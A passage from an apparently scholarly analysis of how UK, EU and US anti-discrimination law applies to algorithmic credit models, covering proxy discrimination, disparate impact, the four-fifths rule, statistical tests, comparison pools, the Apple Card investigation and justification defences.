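The Court returned to the problem in a case about Danish public housing. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), describes a law that aims to reduce public family housing in certain areas. One criterion for selecting the areas is that "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants" have made up more than half of the residents over the last five years. The phrase "non-Western" is plainly about origin, even though it doesn't name an ethnic group. The Court explained how such a criterion could be direct or indirect discrimination. It left the final decision to the Danish court, as Atalay notes in *When Context Disappears* (2026).

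### Checking a model in two steps

Weerts and colleagues, including the three scholars who wrote *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, turn the cases on exact proxies into a two-step procedure for checking a model. The first step looks for "proxy capacity", meaning that an input, or several together, could stand in for the characteristic. The second looks for "proxy use", meaning that the model relies on this capacity in a way that leaves someone worse off.

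To assess capacity, an analyst can start with ordinary measures of association, but these can mislead. Mutual information, for example, measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. In the Adult data, relationship and sex score only 0.271 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the relationship values "husband" and "wife" reveal sex almost perfectly. The score is low because the other values, such as "not in family", reveal much less. An analyst therefore also has to check each value separately.

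The paper suggests testing combinations of inputs by training a second model, of the same kind as the lender's, to predict the characteristic from them. Its example is a boys' school that later admitted girls. Neither having attended the school nor being over a certain age identifies someone as a man, but the two together do. Checking every combination in every subgroup will also turn up some that match the characteristic in the sample only by chance.

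Weerts and colleagues read the cases as requiring a deterministic link between the input and the characteristic, so a strong statistical match is not enough. Their test is whether the person would have met the criterion but for the characteristic. The words "husband" and "wife" pass because sex is part of their meaning. Being born in Laos does not pass, because a country of birth is not an ethnic origin. All 23 people in the data who were born there are recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander, but that sample is tiny.

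To check whether a model used a proxy, the analyst changes only the proxy in one applicant's file and runs the model again. If a refusal becomes an approval, the proxy affected the decision. It need not be the main cause, but it must have had a significant influence on the result. It must also be a reason for the treatment and not just part of the background. For example, if a women-only gym dismisses an employee for stealing from the women's changing room, her sex is part of the background because it gave her access to the room, but the reason for her dismissal is the theft.

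The procedure seems useful for finding the clearest cases, which is its intended purpose. According to the paper, it cannot certify a model as lawful, and no court has explicitly required a deterministic link. The "but for" question is too broad when courts ask it about individuals. A woman who works part-time to look after her children could truthfully say that she would work full-time if she were a man, yet courts treat rules about part-time work as indirect discrimination. The test therefore relies mainly on the requirement of a deterministic link to exclude such cases, and *Hay* and the rulings on religious dress show how loosely the Court of Justice may apply that requirement.

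An analyst may be unable to identify the proxy in a very complex model. Parviainen suggests that claimants could then rely on *CHEZ* and argue about the reasons for the treatment. That argument could succeed against a lender whose emails discuss ethnicity, but it is harder to see how it would succeed against one that bought a model only because it was accurate.

### Why intent matters more in the United States

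The US Supreme Court reached the opposite result to *Dekker* in *General Electric v. Gilbert* (1976). It held that a company benefit plan that covered absence for sickness and accidents but not for pregnancy did not discriminate by sex under Title VII. Kelly-Lyth notes that Justice Stevens, who dissented, reasoned much as the Court of Justice later did. Congress reversed the result in 1978 by adding pregnancy to Title VII's definition of sex, but this left American law without a general rule about exact proxies.

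In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), a company dismissed a 62-year-old employee a few weeks before he would have earned the right to a pension. The pension depended on years of service, which tend to increase with age. The Court held that age and years of service are "analytically distinct", so an employer can act on one without acting on the other. But an employer that used pension status because it assumed that workers close to a pension were old would be acting on age.

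A proxy therefore amounts to disparate treatment when the decision-maker uses it to sort people by the characteristic. The standard example in lending is redlining, in which lenders refused to serve neighbourhoods because of their racial composition. An American court might well have reached the same result as the Court of Justice in *CHEZ*, given what the company had said about Roma, but *Hay* would have been much harder to win.

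According to Weerts and colleagues, most scholars think an American lender can usually avoid disparate treatment by leaving protected characteristics out of its model. Lenders' lists of permitted variables fit this approach. Sargeant and Magnusson call the American doctrine "input-focused" and warn that it has led computer scientists to recommend deleting protected characteristics from the data even in places like Britain, where this does not prevent liability. American credit claims about unintended proxies have usually relied on disparate impact, so they are most at risk from the 2026 amendment to Regulation B.

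### Postcode and first language

In a segregated city, a postcode can be a good guide to ethnicity, but few postcodes contain only one ethnic group. If a lender's model gives a postcode a low score because past borrowers there often defaulted, the claim in Britain or the EU would be for indirect race discrimination. It would be for direct discrimination if the lender had singled out the area because of its residents' race.

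A lender can treat ethnicity as a reason for its decisions even if it cares only about creditworthiness. Hinsch, in *Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, observes that bank managers may consider sex or place of residence only to infer creditworthiness, which they cannot observe directly. That is probably true of most lenders, but it does not settle the legal question, since the Bulgarian company could likewise have said that it cared only about tampering. Ethnicity is one of the lender's reasons if it infers the residents' ethnicity from the address and their reliability from their ethnicity, but probably not if it relies only on repayment records for the address.

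The case is harder if the lender later learns that the postcode tracks race and keeps using it. *CHEZ* covers practices that a company introduced or "maintained" for reasons relating to ethnicity. But under the account that Campbell and Smith defend, knowing about the effect is not direct discrimination unless the lender also acts because of it.

First language is usually more closely tied to ethnicity than a postcode is, which is partly why the Finnish tribunal objected to lenders using it. But the most relevant EU authority favours lenders. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish finance company asked a Danish citizen born in Bosnia for extra proof of identity before giving him a car loan, because his driving licence showed he was born outside the EU and its close trading partners. The Court of Justice held that ethnic origin depends on several factors and cannot be presumed from a country of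 birth. It found neither direct nor indirect discrimination.

A rule that favours native speakers of the national language will therefore probably count as indirect discrimination at most, because the people it disadvantages belong to many ethnic groups. But a claim of direct discrimination would be fairly strong against a model that marks down people whose first language is Romani, because nearly all of them will be Roma. Many Roma speak another language first, but even the strict British test does not require a criterion to disadvantage everyone in the group. The lender would cite *Jyske Finans* to argue that language, like birthplace, is only one element of ethnic origin.

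### Phones, hair and part-time work

The type of phone an applicant uses is a weak proxy for sex, race or religion. People of every sex, race and religion use Android phones, so a rule against Android users is indirect discrimination at most, unless the lender chose it to exclude a group. But Weerts and colleagues point out that a phone's location data can be precise enough to show which of two neighbouring toilets someone used, or that they regularly visit a place of worship. A lender that feeds such data into its model may have near-exact proxies for sex and religion, even if no column mentions either.

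Hair length is a less realistic input, although software could estimate it from an identity photograph. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women have the income and payment history from the earlier example, in which 11% of the men and 9% of the women default. Suppose also that 90% of the women and 10% of the men have long hair, and that hair length doesn't help predict repayment once sex is known. The default rate is then 9.2% among the 1,000 applicants with long hair (0.9 × 9% + 0.1 × 11%) and 10.8% among the 1,000 with short hair. With a cut-off of 10%, the lender approves everyone with long hair and refuses everyone else, so it lends to 900 women and 100 men.

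When the lender used sex itself, each refused man had a claim for direct discrimination. If the lender uses hair length instead, a British court would probably classify the rule as indirect discrimination, because the lender also refuses 100 women with short hair. One could object that hair length predicts default here only because it predicts sex. Weerts and colleagues cite two American scholars, Prince and Schwarcz, who reserve the term "proxy discrimination" for inputs of this kind, but even they classify it as a form of disparate impact.

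The objection is stronger as evidence of the lender's reasons. If a lender cannot explain why hair length should matter, that suggests it wanted to judge applicants by sex, which would be direct discrimination in Europe and disparate treatment in the United States. The inference is weaker if an automated procedure picked hair length from thousands of inputs and nobody noticed.

Part-time work, unlike hair length, has an obvious connection with repayment through income. In *Bilka* (1986), a German department store made part-time staff, most of whom were women, meet extra conditions for its pension scheme. The Court of Justice treated this as a question of indirect discrimination, which the store could justify by showing a real business need. A lender's use of part-time work should also be treated as a question of indirect discrimination, since many men work part-time too. But a lender that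 already knows an applicant's income and job security may struggle to explain why it also needs to know her hours.

American credit law deals with this input more directly. Regulation B forbids lenders to discount or exclude income because it comes from part-time employment, although they may consider its amount and whether it is likely to continue. An applicant can rely on that rule without statistics or proof of intent.

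### A model that reconstructs sex from everything else

Suppose that no single input reveals sex, but an analyst can predict it with 99% accuracy from all of them combined. The lender's model could therefore infer sex, but it might use the inputs only to predict repayment. To find out which it does, the analyst would need to compare the model's results for applicants whose finances match but whose other details point to different sexes. This is easy when only one input is in question, because the analyst can change it and run the model again. But if there are fifty, someone has to decide which ones indicate sex and which describe finances, and some, such as shopping habits or career breaks, may do both.

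If the comparison shows that the model gives lower scores to people whose details suggest that they are men, it is open to argument whether the discrimination is direct or indirect. On a literal reading of the British cases, it is indirect, because the remaining 1% means that the proxy and the characteristic do not correspond exactly. Weerts and colleagues would probably also hesitate to call it direct, because a 99% match is still statistical, and they say it remains to be seen how complex a proxy the courts will accept. The EU cases give more support for a finding of direct discrimination. In *Hay*, the Court made that finding even though the disadvantaged group included an unknown number of heterosexual couples.

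Another argument is that the errors should not matter. British law can protect people who are treated as having a characteristic they lack. In a case that the UK Supreme Court later discussed in *Lee*, workmates had taunted a heterosexual man as if he were gay. Most of the judges in the Court of Appeal thought the taunts counted as sexual orientation harassment, even though he was not gay. If a lender's system estimates each applicant's sex and deducts points from those it classifies as men, a woman misclassified as a man loses points too. On this argument, the criterion is sex itself, measured with some error.

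That argument seems strong for a system with a separate step that estimates sex, particularly if someone built the step on purpose. American law would probably treat a deliberate step as disparate treatment too. Most credit models have no such step. They turn fifty inputs into one number, and the information about sex is spread across the weights. A lender could fairly reply that its model never classifies anyone as a man or a woman. Under current case law, a British court would more likely than not accept that and treat the claim as indirect discrimination.

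## Disparate impact and indirect discrimination: the elements and the statistical proof

The women refused by the hypothetical lender have a weak claim for direct discrimination, because men with the same income did no better. A claim for indirect discrimination, or disparate impact in American terms, starts from the outcome, which here is that the lender approved 60% of the men and 45% of the women. If a neutral rule produced that gap, the lender may have to justify the rule, even if nobody there intended to turn women away.

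### From a power station to part-time pay

Before 1965, the Duke Power Company employed black workers at its Dan River plant in North Carolina only in the labor department, where the highest wage was lower than the lowest wage in the plant's other operating departments. From 1955 it required a high school diploma for jobs in those departments. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it also began to require passing scores on two aptitude tests. According to the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of black men. White employees without diplomas who had joined before the diploma rule were doing their jobs well.

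The lower courts found that the company had no discriminatory purpose. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the company had broken the law anyway. Both requirements excluded black workers at a much higher rate than white workers, and the company had not shown that either was related to job performance. The Court called such requirements "built-in headwinds" and wrote that Congress had aimed Title VII at the consequences of employment practices, "not simply the motivation".

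In 1989 the Supreme Court made disparate-impact claims under Title VII harder to win. *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* concerned Alaskan salmon canneries where most cannery workers were nonwhite and most other employees were white. The Court held that plaintiffs must identify the particular practice that caused such an imbalance, and that they also carry the burden of persuasion on the employer's justification. Congress overrode the second holding in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into Title VII for the first time. The Act left in place the requirement to identify a particular practice, according to *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch.

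Britain borrowed the idea in the Sex Discrimination Act 1975, after the home secretary learned about *Griggs* on a visit to the United States. The Act prohibited unjustified requirements with which a "considerably smaller" proportion of women than men could comply.

In European Community law, the concept of indirect discrimination grew out of disputes about part-time pay. A clothing factory in England paid part-timers 10% less per hour than full-timers, and all but one of its part-timers were women. In *Jenkins v Kingsgate* (1981), the Court of Justice held that the lower rate could breach the equal pay rule if it was really an indirect way of paying women less. The ruling left unclear whether the employer's motive mattered. In *Bilka* (1986), which concerned a department store, the Court held that the effect on women was enough unless the employer could justify the practice.

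These early cases relied on counts of men and women. In *O'Flynn* (1996), which concerned a British grant for funerals held in the United Kingdom, the Court said that a migrant worker had to prove only that the rule was liable to hurt more migrants than locals, not that it had done so in practice. The EU directives since 2000 follow this approach and cover any neutral provision, criterion or practice that "would put" a protected group at a particular disadvantage.

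### The elements side by side

| | US disparate impact | Section 19 of the Equality Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the claimant identifies | A particular practice | A provision, criterion or practice |
| What the claimant proves | The practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group | The rule puts, or would put, people who share the characteristic at a particular disadvantage, and puts the claimant at that disadvantage |
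| The defence | Business necessity | Objective justification |
| If the defence succeeds | The claimant can still win by showing a less discriminatory alternative | No separate step, though the court may consider alternatives when it assesses proportionality |

The EU directives follow the British pattern. *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) describes how American courts and agencies extended the three-step test from employment law to lending. Whether ECOA itself contains the test is now in dispute.

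The UK Supreme Court held unanimously in *Essop v Home Office* (2017) that a claimant does not have to explain why a rule disadvantages her group, reversing the Court of Appeal. Civil servants seeking promotion had to pass a generic test, the Core Skills Assessment. A report for the Home Office found that black and minority ethnic candidates passed at 40.3% of the rate of white candidates, and candidates aged 35 or over at 37.4% of the rate of younger ones. The odds of either gap arising by chance were about one in a thousand, but nobody could say what caused the gaps.

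Lady Hale reasoned that section 19 requires a causal link between the rule and the disadvantage, while direct discrimination requires a causal link between the characteristic and the treatment. The reason for the disadvantage can lie outside the defendant's control and need not be unlawful. For example, a minimum height rule disadvantages women because they are on average shorter than men. The rule also need not disadvantage every member of the group, so a claim can succeed even if some black candidates pass the test.

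This helps a claimant challenging a model that nobody fully understands. She would need to show that the model approves women at a lower rate, but she could leave the lender to work out why. At the invented lender, the known reason is that women applicants have lower incomes and the model gives income heavy weight. Under *Essop*, her claim can succeed even though the lender did not create the difference in incomes.

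She must also show that the rule disadvantaged her personally. Lady Hale noted that an employer could defeat the claim of a candidate who failed because he did not prepare or did not finish the test. The weight the lender gives to income did not harm the 100 women it refused in the high-income band. It also refused 450 women in the low-income band. If low-income women had cleared the cut-off at the high-income rate of 75%, the lender would still have refused 150 of them, so the weight on income probably made the difference for about 300. An expert could look for those 300 by rerunning each file through the model with a higher income, whereas nobody could identify them if a person had made the decisions.

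The 225 low-income men whom the lender refused may also have a claim. Sargeant and Magnusson point to section 19A, in force since 2024, which lets someone without the protected characteristic sue if the rule puts them at substantively the same disadvantage as the group that has it. Parliament modelled the section on *CHEZ*, in which Nikolova was not Roma but had a meter on a pylon like her Roma neighbours. No reported case has applied the section to credit, but its wording seems to cover a man whom the lender marks down for a low income.

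### Effects, or evidence of intent?

The Office of Legal Counsel would give American disparate impact a much narrower role. Its opinion concludes that disparate impact is constitutional only as a way to detect practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. The Office argues that an employer who fears being sued over statistics will hire by race to even out the numbers, so the government would be indirectly compelling discrimination that the Constitution forbids. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court held that New Haven violated Title VII by discarding the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better.

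*Griggs* is a problem for this view because Duke Power lost despite a finding that it had no discriminatory purpose. The Office of Legal Counsel reasonably doubts that finding, since the company had strictly segregated its jobs and introduced the tests on the day the statute took effect. But the Supreme Court accepted the finding and still ruled against the company, and the test Congress enacted in 1991 does not require intent. The opinion is therefore unconvincing as an account of existing law, though it may be better as a prediction of what the Supreme Court will do. It relies heavily on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Court read a voting rights provision about discriminatory results as reaching only cases with a strong inference of intentional discrimination.

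The opinion does not bind courts, and private plaintiffs can still sue under Title VII. The State Attorneys General's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, from fourteen states including New York and California, maintains that disparate impact remains enforceable under both federal and state law and that federal agencies cannot rewrite statutes by memorandum. In the Office of Legal Counsel's view, and under British law, men and white people can bring these claims on the same terms as anyone else, although several American scholars have argued otherwise.

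### Which practice, when a model decides?

A claimant could challenge one input (such as income), the cut-off, or the whole system that approves or rejects applications.

Older British law would have ruled out the first option. In *Perera v Civil Service Commission* (1983), an interview board had weighed a candidate's experience in Britain, command of English, nationality and age. The Court of Appeal held that none of these was a "requirement or condition", because none was an absolute bar. An input that only raises or lowers a credit score would have failed the same test. Legislators later replaced those words with "provision, criterion or practice", and an input that merely counts against someone is a criterion in the ordinary sense. British courts also give claimants some freedom to choose which rule to challenge. In *Allonby v Accrington and Rossendale College* (2001), the Court of Appeal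 said that if a claimant can realistically identify a rule that supports her case, it doesn't matter that the employer could describe the same facts as a different, harmless rule.

Testing inputs one at a time can miss the cause of a gap, though. Suppose the lender's records include both income and monthly rent, and either one is enough to sort applicants into the same two bands. If an expert removes income and retrains the model, it relies on rent, and the lender still approves 600 men and 450 women. If she removes rent and keeps income, the result is the same. The gap remains when either input is removed, so neither is a but-for cause, even though together they account for all of it. Real credit files contain dozens of overlapping inputs, so a court that examined them one by one might find that nothing caused the gap.

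In employment cases, the 1991 Act lets a plaintiff treat a decision-making process as one practice if its elements cannot be separated for analysis. A memorandum by the bill's sponsors gave the example of an employer that uses height and weight rules together to measure strength. A score built from fifty interacting inputs fits this provision well. In *Mobley v. Workday*, applicants over 40 challenged hiring software. In a preliminary ruling in 2025, a federal judge in California let the case go forward on behalf of a group, treating the company's AI recommendation system as a single policy. ECOA and the Fair Housing Act have no equivalent provision, though courts have often looked to Title VII when interpreting them.

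A simple scorecard may be harder to challenge as a whole than an opaque model. Anyone can see how many points each answer is worth, so the defendant can argue that the scorecard's elements are separable and that the plaintiff must choose one to challenge.

The lender's defence also depends on what the claimant challenges. If she challenges the whole model, she can easily show that it produced the gap, but the lender can respond with evidence that the model predicts default well overall. The lender has to defend the weight on income if she challenges that instead. A sensible claimant against the invented lender would plead both challenges.

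The cut-off applies equally to everyone and carries no information about sex, but it determines how differences in scores turn into differences in approvals. American law gives a claimant some help in challenging a cut-off. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written exam required for promotion. The state then promoted a higher share of the black candidates than of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that this final result did not excuse an exam that had stopped individual black candidates from being promoted. A lender that screens out applicants below a minimum income before running its model could face the same kind of claim, whatever its final approval rates.

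### "Robust causality"

In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), a Dallas non-profit complained that the state was granting too many tax credits for low-income housing in black neighbourhoods and too few in white suburbs. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. Gillis and colleagues note that eleven appellate courts had already taken this position. But the Court announced a "robust causality requirement", under which a claim based on a statistical imbalance fails if the plaintiff cannot point to a policy that causes it. When the case returned to the trial court, the non-profit lost, partly because it had attacked the state's general use of discretion rather than a specific policy.

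A common practice is easier to show when a model makes the decisions than when people do. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled that about 1.5 million women could not sue together over pay and promotion, because thousands of store managers had made those decisions at their own discretion and the Court saw no common practice in that. A lender that runs every application through one formula does have a common practice.

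The harder issue is which difference the defendant must have caused. The invented lender's model caused the gap between the 60% and 45% approval rates, because a model without income would have approved men and women at about the same rate. But the lender did not cause women to earn less. *Inclusive Communities* says defendants should not be liable for "racial disparities they did not create", and appellate courts have disagreed about what this means.

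In *Reyes v. Waples Mobile Home Park* (2018), a Virginia landlord required every adult tenant to prove legal residence. By the plaintiffs' figures, 36.4% of Latinos in the state were undocumented, compared with 3.6% of other residents. The Fourth Circuit held that this disparity was enough to show causation, because the landlord's policy made immigration status a reason to lose a home. The Fifth Circuit took a stricter view in *Inclusive Communities Project v. Lincoln Property* (2019). Landlords around Dallas had refused tenants with housing vouchers, most of whom were black. The court dismissed the claim, largely because the landlords had not caused the racial make-up of voucher holders or where they lived.

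The refused women have shown causation under the reasoning in *Reyes*, but probably not under *Lincoln Property*. The Office of Legal Counsel takes a similarly strict view, saying that "external factors" must not have caused the disparity. Taken to its conclusion, the stricter view would have defeated the claim in *Griggs* itself, because Duke Power did not run North Carolina's segregated schools and had not caused the difference in graduation rates. That seems a strong reason to prefer the Fourth Circuit's approach, but a lender in Texas could still rely on the Fifth Circuit's.

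British claimants must prove causation too, and Lady Hale said in *Essop* that a correlation is not the same as a causal link. But she required only a causal link between the rule and the disadvantage, which is close to the reasoning in *Reyes*.

### The four-fifths rule

The best-known American yardstick for a disparity comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, agencies generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact if a group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. For the invented lender, the adverse impact ratio is

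0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75,

which is below 0.80.

The guidelines treat this as a rule of thumb. A smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small. Sargeant and Magnusson criticise computer scientists for presenting the rule as a legal definition of discrimination, which it never was. It was written for employment, and lenders and their advisers adopted the ratio as a convenient check.

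It also has a flaw that matters greatly for credit. Suppose the lender keeps the same scores and applicants but moves the cut-off.

| Cut-off | High-income applicants approved | Low-income applicants approved | Men approved | Women approved | Women's approval rate ÷ men's | Women's refusal rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40% | 5% | 295 | 190 | 0.64 | 1.15 |
| Original | 75% | 25% | 600 | 450 | 0.75 | 1.38 |
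| Lenient | 90% | 60% | 810 | 720 | 0.89 | 1.47 |

The lender passes the four-fifths rule comfortably with the lenient cut-off, although women are 47% more likely than men to be turned down. It fails badly with the strict cut-off, although the refusal rates are fairly close. Because the rule compares approval rates, a lender that approves almost everyone will nearly always pass, and one that approves very few can easily fail. Neither the ratio of approval rates nor the ratio of refusal rates is the correct one, so it makes sense to report both, along with the gap in percentage points.

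The rule's official standing has weakened in 2026. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded in June that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, though its detailed criticism concerns their requirements for studies of whether a test is valid. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations, effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. The EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November rescinding its version from January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). By late October the proposal had gone to the White House for review, Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The EEOC seems not to have issued a final rule by early December.

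Rescinding the guidelines would remove the federal benchmark but leave the statute unchanged. The National Law Review points out that the burden-shifting test is in Title VII, and that courts may continue to find the guidelines persuasive. A plaintiff could still offer a ratio of 0.75 as evidence, but she would be less able to say that the government regards it as a warning sign.

### Could the gap be chance?

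A ratio doesn't reflect how many people applied. If the lender had approved 12 of 20 men and 9 of 20 women, the ratio would also be 0.75, but approving two more women would have closed most of the gap. American courts therefore usually ask whether chance could explain the difference.

The standard calculation starts by assuming that men and women have the same underlying chance of approval. The lender approved 1,050 of 2,000 applicants, or 52.5%. Even if everyone had that chance, the approval rates for men and women would differ a little from one batch of applications to the next, and the standard error measures the typical size of that difference:

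√(0.525 × 0.475 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 0.0223, or 2.2 percentage points.

The actual gap of 15 points is about 6.7 standard errors, which would arise by chance less than once in a billion batches. With 20 men and 20 women, the standard error is about 16 points, so the same gap is less than one standard error and could easily arise by chance.

In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about the selection of grand juries, the Supreme Court said that a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random. Lower courts have since applied this test to employment, often treating two as the threshold. The invented lender's disparity is well above that threshold.

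Statistical significance shows that a gap is probably not due to chance, but it doesn't measure how large the gap is. If a bank approves 60% of a million men and 59.7% of a million women, the difference is more than four standard errors, though the adverse impact ratio is 0.995. A big lender's model will show statistically significant differences between almost any two groups, which is one reason to also consider the size of the gap.

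The meaning of "chance" is also in some doubt when a model decides. The model is a fixed formula, and an expert with the complete file of decisions can measure the gap in that file exactly. The calculation is still useful if the 2,000 applicants represent a larger population, such as next year's applicants. It then tests whether the model would be likely to disadvantage women again.

### No fixed threshold in Britain or the EU

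The House of Lords once found a sufficient disparity at a ratio that would have passed the four-fifths rule. In *Seymour-Smith*, two women challenged a rule that employees could claim unfair dismissal only after two years in the job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met that condition, a ratio of 0.89. The Court of Justice said in 1999 that this did not appear to be a considerable difference, but that a smaller gap could count if it was persistent and relatively constant. In 2000 a majority of the Law Lords found that the gap had lasted long enough to count, but the government won because it could justify the rule.

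The Court of Appeal went much further in *London Underground v Edwards* (1998). The company had introduced a new shift roster for train operators. All 2,023 men could work it, as could all of the 21 women except Ms Edwards, a single mother. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's was 0.95, but the court upheld her claim. It took into account how few women had the job, and the common knowledge that women are more likely than men to be single parents with young children.

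British tribunals sometimes decide cases without statistics. In *Dobson v North Cumbria Integrated Care NHS Foundation Trust* (2021), a community nurse could not work weekends because of her children. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the lower tribunal should have accepted without evidence that women bear more of the burden of childcare.

EU courts also avoid fixed thresholds. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, finds that the courts decide case by case which groups to compare and how large a gap matters, considering the type of harm and the group's history in the country concerned. As a result, the tests are contradictory in the rare cases where courts use statistics. Wachter and colleagues regard this flexibility as deliberate and mostly good, but they think it works badly for algorithms. People can easily see why a roster that changes at short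 notice is hard on single mothers, but they have no intuition about how a formula with fifty inputs treats the same group, and applicants may never suspect that anything is wrong. Wachter and colleagues propose that courts begin with a standard statistic, conditional demographic disparity.

Their diagnosis seems right. Edwards and Dobson could win with few or no figures because judges already knew that childcare falls mainly on women. Even if the law doesn't formally require statistics, a British or European claimant challenging a credit model will in practice need them about as much as an American does. Her advantage is that a modest gap may be enough, but the difference is only one of degree, since Sargeant and Magnusson observe that smaller disparities are less likely to attract legal scrutiny in Britain too.

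### What disappears within the income bands

The lender's best evidence is its breakdown of approvals by income. It approved men and women at the same rate within each income band, so the adverse impact ratio in each band is 1.

This breakdown helps the lender against a claim of direct discrimination, because income accounts for the whole gap. In an indirect discrimination claim it helps the claimant, because it proves that the weight on income disadvantages women, which is what the claimant alleges. Controlling for the challenged rule will make almost any disparate impact disappear. Duke Power, for example, could have produced a similar table. If its managers treated black and white applicants with diplomas and passing scores alike, the disparity would have vanished once someone controlled for diplomas and scores.

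The breakdown would be a good answer if the women had challenged the lender's use of postcodes instead, because it would show that postcodes added nothing to the gap beyond income. A court therefore needs to know which practice is in dispute before it accepts a statistical control.

Sargeant and Magnusson write that disparities carry little legal weight unless one takes true and legitimate differences between groups into account. That describes the final result of a case better than its first stage, where the claimant has to show a disadvantage. If women do default more often because they earn less, the lender can use that fact to justify its model, but women can still show that the model puts them at a disadvantage. Similarly, a height rule that nobody can justify is unlawful even though men are taller than women on average.

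### The comparison pool

The figures also depend on who is counted. Suppose the invented lender stops scoring low-income applicants and instead advertises a minimum income, so they no longer apply. Its records now show 525 approvals among 700 men and 300 among 400 women. Both approval rates are 75%, so the adverse impact ratio is 1. Among everyone who wanted a loan, however, 52.5% of men and 30% of women get one, a ratio of 0.57. The change has made the outcome worse for women, but the lender's applicant data no longer show any disparity.

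American law does not always require statistics on actual applicants. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), Alabama required prison guards to be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds. The Supreme Court let a rejected woman rely on national figures because people who know they cannot meet a requirement may not apply. By those figures, the two limits together excluded about 41% of women and less than 1% of men.

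The choice of pool can determine the result. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), a suburban district near St. Louis had hired 405 teachers over two years, of whom 15 were black. If the pool of qualified teachers included the city, it was 15.4% black, so one would expect about 62 black hires, and the shortfall was 6.5 standard deviations. Without the city, which had been trying to keep its own teaching staff half black, the pool was 5.7% black. One would then expect about 23 black hires, and the shortfall was 1.7 standard deviations, below the usual threshold. The Supreme Court sent the case back for the trial court to choose the right pool. The case was about intentional discrimination, but the arithmetic is the same for disparate impact.

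In Britain the pool for comparison is normally everyone whom the rule affects. The UK Supreme Court confirmed this in *Naeem*, decided together with *Essop*. Prison chaplains' pay rose with length of service. Until 2002 the prison service had given salaried posts only to Christian chaplains, because it thought there were too few Muslim prisoners to need a salaried imam. Muslims and Christians appointed after 2002 progressed alike, but Muslims earned less on average when all chaplains on the pay scale were compared. The Court held that the comparison had to include all of them because the scale applied to them all. Mr Naeem had therefore shown a disadvantage, but he lost because the prison service justified the pay scale.

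The British approach suggests that the comparison pool for a credit model should be all the applicants the lender scored. A lender would probably prefer to compare only those who met its basic criteria, which is reasonable if the claimant accepts those criteria. If she is challenging them, narrowing the pool has the same effect as controlling for income.

### The Apple Card investigation

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his credit limit on Apple's new credit card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the better credit score. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak reported a similar difference in his household. New York's Department of Financial Services opened an investigation into Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card and made the credit decisions.

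The department published its report in March 2021. It had analysed the bank's underwriting data for nearly 400,000 New York applicants, from the card's launch to the first complaints, using regression, which estimates how much an outcome differs between groups after allowing for other recorded factors. It had also reviewed the bank's policies and individual complaints. The department found that women and men with similar credit characteristics generally got similar results, and it found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, whether deliberate or through disparate impact. The bank could explain the decisions that had drawn complaints by factors such as credit scores, debts and missed payments. Couples who shared all their money had expected the same limit, but the bank assessed each person's own credit history, which could be much more limited for a spouse named on fewer accounts. The department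 criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

The investigation is good evidence that the bank was not treating women worse than comparable men, and the sample was large enough to reveal even a small difference. But this kind of regression does not test whether the credit characteristics themselves put women at a disadvantage. If income were one of the controls, the regression would find no difference between men and women at the invented lender, even though that lender refused 150 more women than men.

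## Justifying a model, and the search for a less discriminatory one

A lender that approves 60% of men and 45% of women can still win its case by justifying the model. American lawyers call this defence business necessity, and British and EU lawyers call it objective justification. Both let a lender refuse people who are unlikely to repay, but the European defence is harder to establish.

### What each defence requires

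The American test differs slightly between statutes. According to *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024), an employer must show that its practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". A defendant under the Fair Housing Act must show that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest. Under ECOA, the practice must meet a "legitimate business need".

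In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court said a job requirement must have a "manifest relationship" to the job. In 1997, a federal court in Illinois adapted the phrase to credit, asking for a manifest relationship to the applicant's creditworthiness. The official commentary on Regulation B long gave an example similar to the invented lender. Requiring a minimum income for an overdraft might exclude more women than men, but it would probably be lawful if the lender could demonstrate a relationship between that income and creditworthiness.

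The European test comes from *Bilka*, the case about part-time staff and pensions. The department store said it wanted fewer part-timers because they tended to refuse to work on Saturdays and in the late afternoon. The Court of Justice left the decision to the German courts, but told them to ask whether the policy met a real need of the business and was appropriate and necessary for meeting it.

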